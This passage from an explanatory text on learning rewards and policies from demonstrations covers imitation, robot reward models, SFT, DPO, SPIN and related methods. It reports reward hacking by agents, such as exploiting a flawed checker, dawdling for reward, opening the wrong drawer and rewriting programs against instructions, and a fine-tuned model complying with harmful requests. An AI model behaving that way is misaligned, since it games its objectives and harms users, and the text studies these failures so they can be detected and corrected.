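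Every type of feedback did worse with fewer labels, but ratings and descriptions declined noticeably more than comparisons, which remained relatively effective. The test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers had set the rating scale and the clusters using the full dataset.

#### Limits of the experiment

The study used expert programs instead of human demonstrators, and the programs varied in quality. On Walker2d, a two-legged body, the four chosen experts scored between 3,717 and 5,860.

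The noise was also a poor imitation of human error. Metz and colleagues changed the recorded states and actions at random without rerunning the simulation. When a real driver turns too late, the car runs wide and every later state is different. In the noisy recordings, the car would stay on the expert's path, with the recorded values varying randomly around it. We can therefore learn little from the results about clumsy human demonstrations.

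The comparison with behavioural cloning has a different weakness, which is that the cloned policies used very small networks. They trained on about 500,000 state-action pairs but had only two layers of 32 units, whereas the reward models had six layers of 256. For the Half Cheetah, the cloned policy had roughly 1,800 weights and the reward model had more than 250,000. A network that small may be unable to copy the expert well, so a poor result for cloning would not show that learning a reward makes better use of demonstrations. A fair test would give the cloned policy a network as large as the expert's.

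### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

A learned reward can differ from the true one and still train a good agent, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a reward for driving has two features. The first, x₁, is 1 when the car is in its lane, and the second, x₂, is 1 when it is on dark asphalt:

$$r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The lane is the only dark surface around. The demonstrator spends all ten steps of a segment in it, while the contrast segment has four steps in the lane and six on pale gravel. The gap between the summed rewards is

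$$10(w_1+w_2) - 4(w_1+w_2) = 6(w_1+w_2)$$

so only the sum of the weights matters. If the sum is 0.5, the gap is 3, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. The weights could be (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) or (1, −0.5). More demonstrations on the same road can't separate them, and on that road all three teach the agent to stay in the lane.

The lane then gets a pale concrete surface, and a dark cycle path opens beside it. With the weights (0.5, 0), the agent still earns 0.5 in the lane and nothing on the cycle path. With (0, 0.5), these rewards are swapped, so the agent drives on the cycle path.

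*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a similar failure in a small grid world, even though the reward model was trained on the true reward for each of an expert's steps. In the original grid, the model's outputs closely matched the true reward, but the model relied on other cues. When the researchers added a second goal, the outputs were distorted but still produced a good policy. In another changed grid, the learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving the agent a true return of zero.

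If a reward model has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, its score changes when only that feature changes. A team can test for this by changing one feature at a time, for instance by recolouring the road in the simulator, and can correct it by adding data in which the relevant and irrelevant features don't always occur together. Suppose one segment spends ten steps in a lane on a dark road, and a contrast segment spends ten steps in a dark car park, outside any lane. If w₁ is the weight on being in a lane and w₂ is the weight on a dark surface, the gap between their scores is 10(w₁ + w₂) − 10w₂ = 10w₁, and the model can no longer fit the label with a w₁ of zero.

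### Robot reward models on bad and unfamiliar behaviour

Many recent robot reward models score a video against a written instruction, so researchers can test them on tasks and failures absent from their training data. These models have learned mostly from successful demonstrations. A common test measures the correlation between the score and elapsed time in a successful video. Liang and colleagues showed that a high correlation proves little, because a score that just reports elapsed time and ignores the video gets a perfect 1, higher than any of the 27 evaluators they tested.

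A harder test used 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels for when the robot made progress and when it had a setback. RoboReward-4B's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with time, but the model detected only 4% of the setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, detected 36% when it compared two moments at a time, but only a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When it was given the whole video in order, 74% of the setbacks it reported were real, but it detected only 24% of those in the videos.

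General-purpose models detected dropped objects more reliably than misplaced ones. Putting an object in the wrong place looks like progress unless the model checks the placement against the instruction. Most of the evaluators that compared pairs of images also reported progress even when the camera didn't show the task. A team can test for this by covering the camera.

Finished attempts were easier to judge. When several attempts at a task differed in how much the robot had completed, the best evaluators picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. A model can therefore be good enough to choose which recordings to keep but too unreliable to reward an agent at every step.

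Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judges in *Position*, a paper that calls for more data on robot failures. When the task was picking up and placing objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts the same way people did. When the task was using tools, they matched people on only 52% to 62% of pairs, and guessing would match on 50%. In one video, two of the models kept raising a robot's score while it spilled nuts beside a plate.

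One of the models then received examples of failures. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for the failures improved it by about 10% on the hardest tasks. The examples came from the tasks in the test, so the benefit may be smaller for new tasks.

Training on failures can help much more. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 simulated attempts, about 70% of them failures. On their test set, four existing reward models scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure between 52% and 75% of the time. Models trained on the new data did so more than 99% of the time. However, the training and test attempts came from the same tasks and the same robot policy, so this doesn't show that the new models would recognise failures on other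 tasks or by other policies.

The proportion of failures in a test also affects how to read the result. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced the model of that name, describes a test on 70 failed and 30 successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. A model that called every attempt a failure would be right 70% of the time. VLAC, one of the models compared, tended to call attempts failures, so it caught many failures but also rejected many successes. Reporting the error rates for failures and successes separately reveals this tendency.

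### Training a new agent on the model

The most direct test of a learned reward is to train an agent on it and measure the agent's success at the task. The results can reverse a ranking of reward models by accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained one reward model to predict progress and success, and another to predict the type of failure as well. The second was slightly less accurate on progress and success. But its reward included penalties for predicted failures, and agents trained on it succeeded in 50.6% of attempts across five tasks, compared with about 40% for agents trained on the first.

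Testing a learned reward model requires training a new agent with it from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model can work for the agent that trained alongside it but fail to train a new one, possibly because the model last learned from a skilled agent's behaviour, while a new agent starts out unskilled.

The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new agents trained on rewards corrected using human preferences did almost as well as possible in three simulated tasks. In one of these, glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training continued for much longer than it had during the correction. A team should therefore train several new agents, at least one of them for longer than the team plans to train in practice.

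### Rewards that favour staying alive

GAIL's always-positive reward, which stops when the episode ends, can discourage an agent from finishing a task.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate the problem with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The demonstrator goes straight through. A dawdling agent reaches the middle, steps back to the start, returns to the middle and only then goes to the goal. The best possible classifier gives a reward of 0.693 for moving from start to middle, 1.099 for reaching the goal and 0 for stepping back, which no demonstration includes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

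$$\text{direct: } 0.693 + 0.99(1.099) \approx 1.78$$

$$\text{dawdling: } 0.693 + 0 + 0.99^2(0.693) + 0.99^3(1.099) \approx 2.44$$

The agent that dawdles gets more reward even though the classifier has made no mistake. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) makes the same point with an ideal classifier that rewards only the expert's actions.

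When the task is to survive, this bias can make a useless reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on the Hopper task, where an episode ends if the robot falls, using an untrained classifier that gave every step the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning.

A reward model trained on pairs can have the same bias, because its zero point is arbitrary. This may have helped the Humanoid agents in the experiments by Metz and colleagues, who did not rescale the learned rewards for Humanoid. Gymnasium's Humanoid gives an agent 5 points for each step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 5,000 points, and the experts averaged about 5,800. If the learned rewards were mostly positive, an agent could have come close to the experts' score largely by staying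 upright.

In tasks with a goal, the sign that a reward model is rewarding survival is that the learned reward keeps rising while episodes grow longer than the demonstrations and few reach the goal. Training another agent on a constant positive reward shows how much of the performance comes from survival alone. Rewards that are always negative encourage an agent to end the episode early, and it may fall over on purpose to stop the penalties.

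As a remedy, Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial "finished" state after each episode and learn a reward for it too. The agent stays in that state forever, so the return from the last step becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_{finished}}{1-\gamma}$$

If the finished state earns 0.693 per step in the three-state example, the direct route is worth 69.7 and the slower one 69.0, so the agent does better by finishing promptly. In two simulated robot-arm tasks, an agent trained on the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the drawback that programmers have to add the extra states to each environment, which turns a task that ends into one that continues indefinitely.

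### When successes and failures rise together

One kind of failure can also become more common even as the success rate rises. When Luo and colleagues trained the drawer-opening policy on Robometer's scores, its success rate rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points. On a real robot, training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

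Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. If a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi_{new}(\xi) \propto \pi_{old}(\xi)\, e^{r(\xi)/\alpha}$$

where ξ is an attempt and α sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, any type of outcome with an above-average score becomes more common. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both replaced attempts that had achieved little.

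A team can check for this before training by running the initial policy, labeling the wrong-object failures and comparing their average score with that of the attempts they could replace. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the researchers' studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions in advance. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. However, it works only for failures that someone has thought to label.

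Luo and colleagues also fixed the drawer reward without labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every drawer except the middle one back in its original position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. Wrong-drawer failures then averaged 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points.

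## Written demonstrations for language models

People can also demonstrate a task by writing. To teach a language model to summarise letters, a person can write summaries of a few thousand letters. As with other demonstrations, engineers can either train the model to imitate the summaries or learn a reward from them.

### Supervised fine-tuning as cloning

A language model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is behavioural cloning with these states and actions. It starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and continues training on demonstrations. For a prompt x and an answer y with m tokens,

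$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}), \qquad L = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where y_{<j} stands for the tokens before token j. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02.

Learning from written demonstrations avoids several problems that arise with robots. The actions come from a fixed list, so a model can give two different openings a probability of 0.5 each instead of averaging them. It can also match the demonstrator exactly, which the more favourable theory of cloning requires. In a simplified text-generation experiment, Foster and colleagues found that performance depended little on the length of the text. The demonstrations don't have to teach grammar or most facts, because the model learned those in pretraining. A model can also answer the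 same prompt a hundred times without anyone resetting physical objects between attempts, so contrast behaviour for training a reward is easy to collect.

But errors can still compound, because a model that wrongly starts an answer with "Yes" has to continue from there. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) give this mismatch between training and use as one reason to train a model on its own answers.

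### How OpenAI collected demonstrations in 2022

To train InstructGPT, a predecessor of today's chatbots, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A screening test checked whether applicants could spot harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves, because users rarely sent instructions to the earlier GPT-3 models. Later, most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to infer what the customer wanted, skip prompts that were too unclear and write a good answer. They had detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

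The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. The researchers put each customer's prompts entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, for the same reason that robot researchers hold out whole recordings instead of single frames. The loss on held-out answers started to rise after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of the model kept improving with more passes. The researchers therefore trained for 16 passes and used a reward model's scores to choose the final version.

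They had trained that reward model on contractors' rankings of several answers to the same prompt. Before using it for reinforcement learning, they shifted the rewards so that the demonstrations scored 0 on average. A positive score therefore meant roughly "better than a typical contractor's answer".

Contractors preferred the model trained on demonstrations to GPT-3, and liked the version further trained with reinforcement learning best. Training on the demonstrations also worked slightly better than training on FLAN or T0, two collections of public language tasks, although the researchers used about a million examples from each. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because public datasets tend to contain tasks that software can grade easily. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about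 57%.

### Experts, recorded work and other models as demonstrators

Researchers can also find demonstrations that people wrote for other purposes. Cai and colleagues suggest highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used 25,000 Reddit stories with high comment scores.

Work on a computer fits the same scheme. The state is the contents of the screen or file, and the action is the next edit, command or click. Damani and colleagues used a simple record of such work, 22,000 pairs that each contain a faulty program and its human author's corrected version. The pairs show what changed but not how the programmer found the fault.

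In many fine-tuning experiments of 2025 and 2026, another model wrote the demonstrations. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, had the model Qwen3-32B answer maths questions several times each, with its reasoning included, and used software to discard wrong answers. This gave them 20,480 demonstrations. They also tried the same demonstrations without the reasoning, and human solutions to the same questions. After training on each dataset, the smaller model Qwen3-14B-Base had these scores:

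| Demonstrations | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Human solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Model's solutions without reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Model's solutions with reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |

The human solutions made the model worse at all three. They were short, of mixed quality and sometimes missing steps, so the result is a poor test of what careful experts could write. It does show that a person's correct answer can be a bad demonstration if they leave out the work that led to it.

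Training on the reasoning made the model comply with harmful requests much more often. Afterward, 67.3% of its responses to such requests contained excuses such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6.3% before training.

### When the writer knows more than the model

A writer can also leave out information the model cannot infer. Suppose a prompt asks when a small bridge was built, and the writer looks it up and answers "1874". The model has no information about this bridge. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the answer "I don't know" and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over 40 plausible years, so each year gets 0.01. The loss on the demonstration is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6.

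If the model puts no probability on admitting ignorance and spreads all of it over the same 40 years, 1874 gets a probability of 0.025 and the loss falls to 3.7. The model has learned to name a year without learning anything about the bridge. After many such demonstrations, it may confidently name a year for any bridge. The same problem arises when a robot's operator can feel an object's weight but the policy receives only camera images. A writer who lacks information the model has causes the opposite problem, because "I don't know" trains the model to withhold an answer it could have given.

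*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of false confidence. A prompt asked how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration began with a caveat about the lack of current data, then gave buses as the answer. A model fine-tuned on a large set of similar dialogues answered that 55% used cars, 23% used public transport, 12% cycled and 10% walked. The researchers suspected that it had made the figures up. This single example doesn't show that the demonstrations caused the model to invent figures.

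Other results suggest that human demonstrations don't always make models less truthful. Ouyang and colleagues gave models tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%, but InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations may not explain the difference. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the human maths solutions lowered the reasoning scores but raised the score on HaluEval, a truthfulness test, from 54.7% to 62.7%. The bridge example explains how the harm can arise, but none of these results measures how common it is.

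Reinforcement learning can discourage guessing because it scores the model's own answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an admission of ignorance 0, guessing among 40 equally likely years scores −0.95 on average. The penalty for wrong answers is necessary because if they scored 0 too, guessing would still score higher on average than admitting ignorance.

### Preferring the demonstration to the model's own answer

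Since a language model can answer any prompt in the dataset, engineers can pair each demonstration with the model's own answer and label the demonstration as better. SPIN, the method of Chen, Deng and colleagues, does this in rounds:

1. Start from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations.
2. Have it answer the same prompts.
3. Train a new version to favour the demonstrations over these answers.
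4. Use the new version to generate the answers for the next round.

SPIN doesn't train a separate reward model. It relies on the same formula as the drawer-opening check: with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the old policy, training on a reward r ideally gives probabilities proportional to p_old e^{r/λ}. Solving for r gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln\frac{p_{new}(y \mid x)}{p_{old}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

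The constant cancels when two answers share a prompt, so the change in an answer's log-probability can stand in for its reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on human comparisons, rests on the same substitution. The Bradley–Terry loss for a demonstration y_d and a sampled answer y_s is then

$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\lambda(\rho_d - \rho_s)}\right), \qquad \rho = \ln\frac{p_{new}}{p_{old}}$$

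Suppose λ is 1, and training has changed the log-probability of the demonstration by 0.4 and that of the sample by −0.6. The demonstration is now about 1.5 times as likely as before, and the sample a little over half as likely. The gap between the two changes is 1, so the probability that the demonstration wins is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. The loss depends only on this gap, so changes of −0.2 and −1.2 would give the same loss even though the demonstration had become less likely.

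Chen, Deng and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used 50,000 prompts from its own fine-tuning data. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over successive rounds of training. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than one percentage point. The researchers describe the demonstrations as human, but OpenAI's models generated the dialogues. The experiment therefore shows that a model can keep learning from a stronger model's answers, and it isn't direct evidence about human writing.

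*DITTO*, a method from Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, needs fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. It ranks them above every answer the model generates, and ranks answers from later versions of the model above those from earlier ones:

$$\text{demonstrations} \succeq \text{current version} \succeq \dots \succeq \text{first version}$$

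Seventy percent of the training pairs compare a demonstration with output from the current version of the model, 20% compare a demonstration with output from an earlier version, and 10% compare outputs from two versions. The last group relies on the model improving in every round, which isn't guaranteed, though Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually did.

In a test of DITTO, 16 people edited emails drafted by GPT-4 until they were satisfied, and the edited emails were used as demonstrations. Evaluators preferred DITTO's emails to those from other methods. Its win rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants had written themselves. DITTO is therefore a good option for learning personal style, because one person can't supply thousands of examples.

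### When the model's answer is better

Both methods assume that the demonstration is at least as good as the sample. If a reader would prefer the sample, the loss still lowers its probability. In the worked pair, the wrong label makes training widen the gap, whereas the correct label would give a loss of −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training would narrow it.

These labels always err in the demonstrator's favour, which does more harm than a few wrong labels outweighed by right ones. Suppose readers would prefer the human answer in 70% of a certain kind of pair. With readers' labels, the loss would be lowest when the gap between the two answers' rewards was ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If every label favours the human answer, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the reward model rates the human answers far too highly relative to the others.

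SPIN stops changing the model once the model's answers are distributed like the demonstrations, because the two answers in each pair are then interchangeable and the updates toward one and away from the other cancel out. But the model then also matches the demonstrations on prompts where it used to do better. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human data limits how well the model can perform.

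Shaikh and colleagues proved that DITTO can exceed the demonstrator if the demonstrator's average reward is far enough below the best achievable and the trained model is close enough to the best policy. A team can't check these conditions without knowing the true reward. The simplest precaution is to show readers a sample of the demonstrations paired with model answers, without saying which is which, and to drop or relabel the kinds of prompt on which readers often prefer the model's answer.

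### Learning a reward for reasoning

Maths and coding problems often come with an automatic checker, so reinforcement learning can reward the model whenever its answer passes. Essays and poems have no such checker, but there may be plenty of good examples of them. Cai and colleagues therefore used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from expert answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning fits this task badly because the expert's answer usually comes without the reasoning behind it. Many lines of reasoning could lead to the same answer, and the exact likelihood would require summing over all of them. Cai and colleagues instead adjust a reward r in the direction

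$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{expert}[\nabla r] - \mathbb{E}_{model}[\nabla r]\Big)$$

which raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of whatever the model currently generates, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The model can reach a high reward by any reasoning that works.

In RARO, a critic receives a question with the expert's answer and the model's, reasons about them, and picks the one it thinks is the expert's. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it is right, and the model gets 1 if the critic picks the model's answer by mistake. The critic can also declare a tie. If a tie gives it 0.55, it should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. The model also gets a partial reward for a tie, so it doesn't have to look better than an expert whose answer it has matched. Allowing ties weakens the assumption that the expert's answer is always better.

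The table compares RARO with ordinary fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that used a real checker. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a set of harder maths problems. For poetry, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the expert's.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
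| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Poetry tests the method's purpose better than maths, where the critic can use the expert's answer much like an answer key. GPT-5 judged the trained model's poem better than the expert's a quarter of the time. A rule that always labels the expert's poem as better would have mislabelled those pairs.

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method and retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Without the tie option, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6%, but each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the drop could be due to chance. When the critic had to decide without reasoning, accuracy fell to 35.9%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

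*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method that can also score parts of an expert's written reasoning. The learned reward can be used to train a model, rank answers to a question, or help find errors in reasoning.

A reward learned from demonstrations may capture style better than correctness. In their bug-fixing experiments, Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human fixes from the model's, as in GAIL. A model trained only on the classifier's score made small, human-looking edits but fixed no more bugs than before training. A model trained only to pass tests fixed more bugs but rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to.

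Damani and colleagues then multiplied the two signals:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes the tests}] \times D$$

where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the fix. A fix that passes with a D of 0.7 earns 0.7, and one that fails earns 0. This raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, training on the checker alone taught the model to exploit the flaw. With the human examples added, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with very little cheating.

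For stories, the classifier's input was short descriptions of the text rather than the text itself. Otherwise it might have learned to recognise human writing by its length, word choice or formatting, just as a classifier trained on recordings might rely on whether they were made in daylight or at night.

### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach skills that survive a change of rules. In a card game, a model with 11 billion parameters had to make 24 from four cards. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The results under the new rules, with success rates for the card game and accuracy per step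 for navigation, were:

| Task | Before | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Accuracy probably fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because the model kept giving compass directions, which no longer counted as correct. A gradual loss of skill would not explain so large a drop. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes this sort of failure to training with the same instructions every time. When the researchers varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the demonstrations, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests.

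Short training can also make fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through their maths demonstrations. It improved at maths but gained little on some other tasks and got worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, performance on many tasks fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting level. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same data, so the model must already be fairly capable to benefit. With equal numbers of training updates, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, but the researchers didn't match the total computation and don't claim a general advantage.

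Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually gets more data than ordinary fine-tuning. In their experiments, it used eight answers per maths question, while fine-tuning used one. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per question did worse, but fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had found, did almost as well. Fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning when they also included about 98,000 incorrect answers.

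The choice of demonstrator mattered too. With one answer per question, demonstrations from the model's own reinforcement-trained version transferred better than those from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The best large dataset took 90% of its answers from the reinforcement-trained version and 10% from the stronger model, and fine-tuning on it beat reinforcement learning. This shows that fine-tuning can pass on skills that generalise, but not that a team can skip reinforcement learning, since most of the answers came from a model already trained that way.

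Some of the measured gap may also come from formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, far below random guessing. Its answers were probably in a form the scoring software couldn't read.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or do arithmetic, then tested them on the other tasks, on maths and on safety. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with little loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning caused much larger losses. Lowering the learning rate for fine-tuning reduced these losses but also the gain on the new task.

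Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter language model and in a robot policy, which learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers. They could predict the amount of forgetting from how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from the original. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

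$$KL(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the original model gives the first one 90% of the time and the second 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards both equally and has no reason to change this, so the divergence can stay at 0. If the demonstrator always writes the second solution, fine-tuning moves the model towards it. By the time the percentages have swapped, the divergence is 1.76, although the model is no more accurate than before.

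The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition test and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then built demonstrations for the image test that were always correct but required the smallest possible change in the model's behavior. Fine-tuning on these caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers the model learns from, and fine-tuning can preserve old skills if the demonstrations are close to what the model already does.

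The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the underlying difference is whether the model trains on the demonstrator's answers or its own. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested how recent the model's own answers have to be to limit forgetting. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

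Human demonstrations can still guide this kind of training. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a method in which a copy of the model that has seen a demonstration supervises answers the model generated without it. As with DAgger, the learner gets guidance in situations it reaches itself, but nobody has to label them by hand. *InfoSFT* (2026) keeps the original demonstrations and gives some tokens more weight than others, which also improved the balance between learning and forgetting.

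### Demonstrations in current training pipelines

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations first and then with reinforcement learning, and this order is still common. Damani and colleagues describe starting reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned model as the standard way to combine the two. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could not improve their model until fine-tuning had taught it to produce answers in a consistent format. Chen, Razin and colleagues say that when there are no human answers, the usual first step is to fine-tune the model on its own correct answers.

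Human demonstrations don't always suit this first step. The human bug fixes contained only the finished code, so fine-tuning on them would have trained the model to answer without reasoning. Damani and colleagues instead started reinforcement learning from a general-purpose chat model and used the human fixes only to train the classifier.

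## Choosing between copying, a learned reward and a combination

Behavioural cloning is usually the first thing to try. It is cheap, it shows how far the demonstrations alone can take the agent, and many combined methods start from a cloned policy anyway. The harder decision is whether to stop there or to add a learned reward and let the agent practise. It depends mainly on these questions:

| Question | Favours copying | Favours a learned reward |
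|---|---|---|
| Can the agent practise safely? | No, failures could hurt someone or break something | Yes, in a simulator or where failures are cheap |
| How skilled is the demonstrator? | Good enough for the job | Mediocre, but people can recognise better behaviour |
| Do the demonstrations cover the situations the agent will meet? | Yes | No, but the agent can reach them in practice |
| How much computing can the team afford? | Enough for supervised learning | Enough for long reinforcement learning runs |
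| Will the robot or its surroundings change? | No | Yes |
| How will people correct mistakes? | By showing the right action | By judging the agent's behaviour |

Practice is especially difficult on a real robot. Gao and colleagues point out that each attempt takes time, equipment and often human effort, and that a failure can leave the robot unable to continue. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) describes *SAILOR*, a robot learning system that trained for 36 hours on one graphics processor and took 500,000 steps in a simulator. At ten steps a second, a real robot would need about 14 hours of movement to take that many steps, not counting the time to put objects back.

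A learned reward is most attractive when conditions change. If a team fits its robot with a heavier arm, a cloned policy may no longer work. An accurate reward still applies, and the team can use it to compute a new policy without new demonstrations. However, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) describes cloning as easier and often sufficient, because it doesn't require a model of how the world responds to actions.

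Unfortunately, a learned reward is also least certain here, because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that under the noisy-choice model, every reward that exactly explains the demonstrator's choices gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment works as before. With the heavier arm, those rewards may rank policies differently.

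Cloned policies and reward models are also corrected differently. If a cloned policy grips a cup by the rim, someone has to record the right grip. With a reward model, a person can compare two clips instead, and the team can check directly whether the model scores the rim grip too highly. But the agent must then train again, and it may find another bad grip that the model scores highly.

### Is copying safer?

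The best argument for copying in risky settings is that a good copy seldom does anything a person wouldn't do. Suppose a driver has an accident in 0.1% of drives, and a cloned policy departs from the driver's behaviour in at most 2% of drives. Even if all of those drives ended in an accident, the policy's accident rate would be at most 2.1%. An agent that maximises a learned reward has no such limit, because the highest-scoring behaviour may be something no person has ever done, like the trick that the T-REX agent found in Qbert.

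However, 2.1% is 21 times the driver's own accident rate. Small errors can compound until the car is in a situation the driver never faced, where the policy has no example to copy. The policy also copies the driver's faults, such as the aggressive driving that participants in Basu and colleagues' study didn't want from their cars.

A compromise is to let the agent practise but penalise it for moving away from the cloned policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength α, ideal training can multiply the probability of any behaviour by at most

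$$e^{1/\alpha}$$

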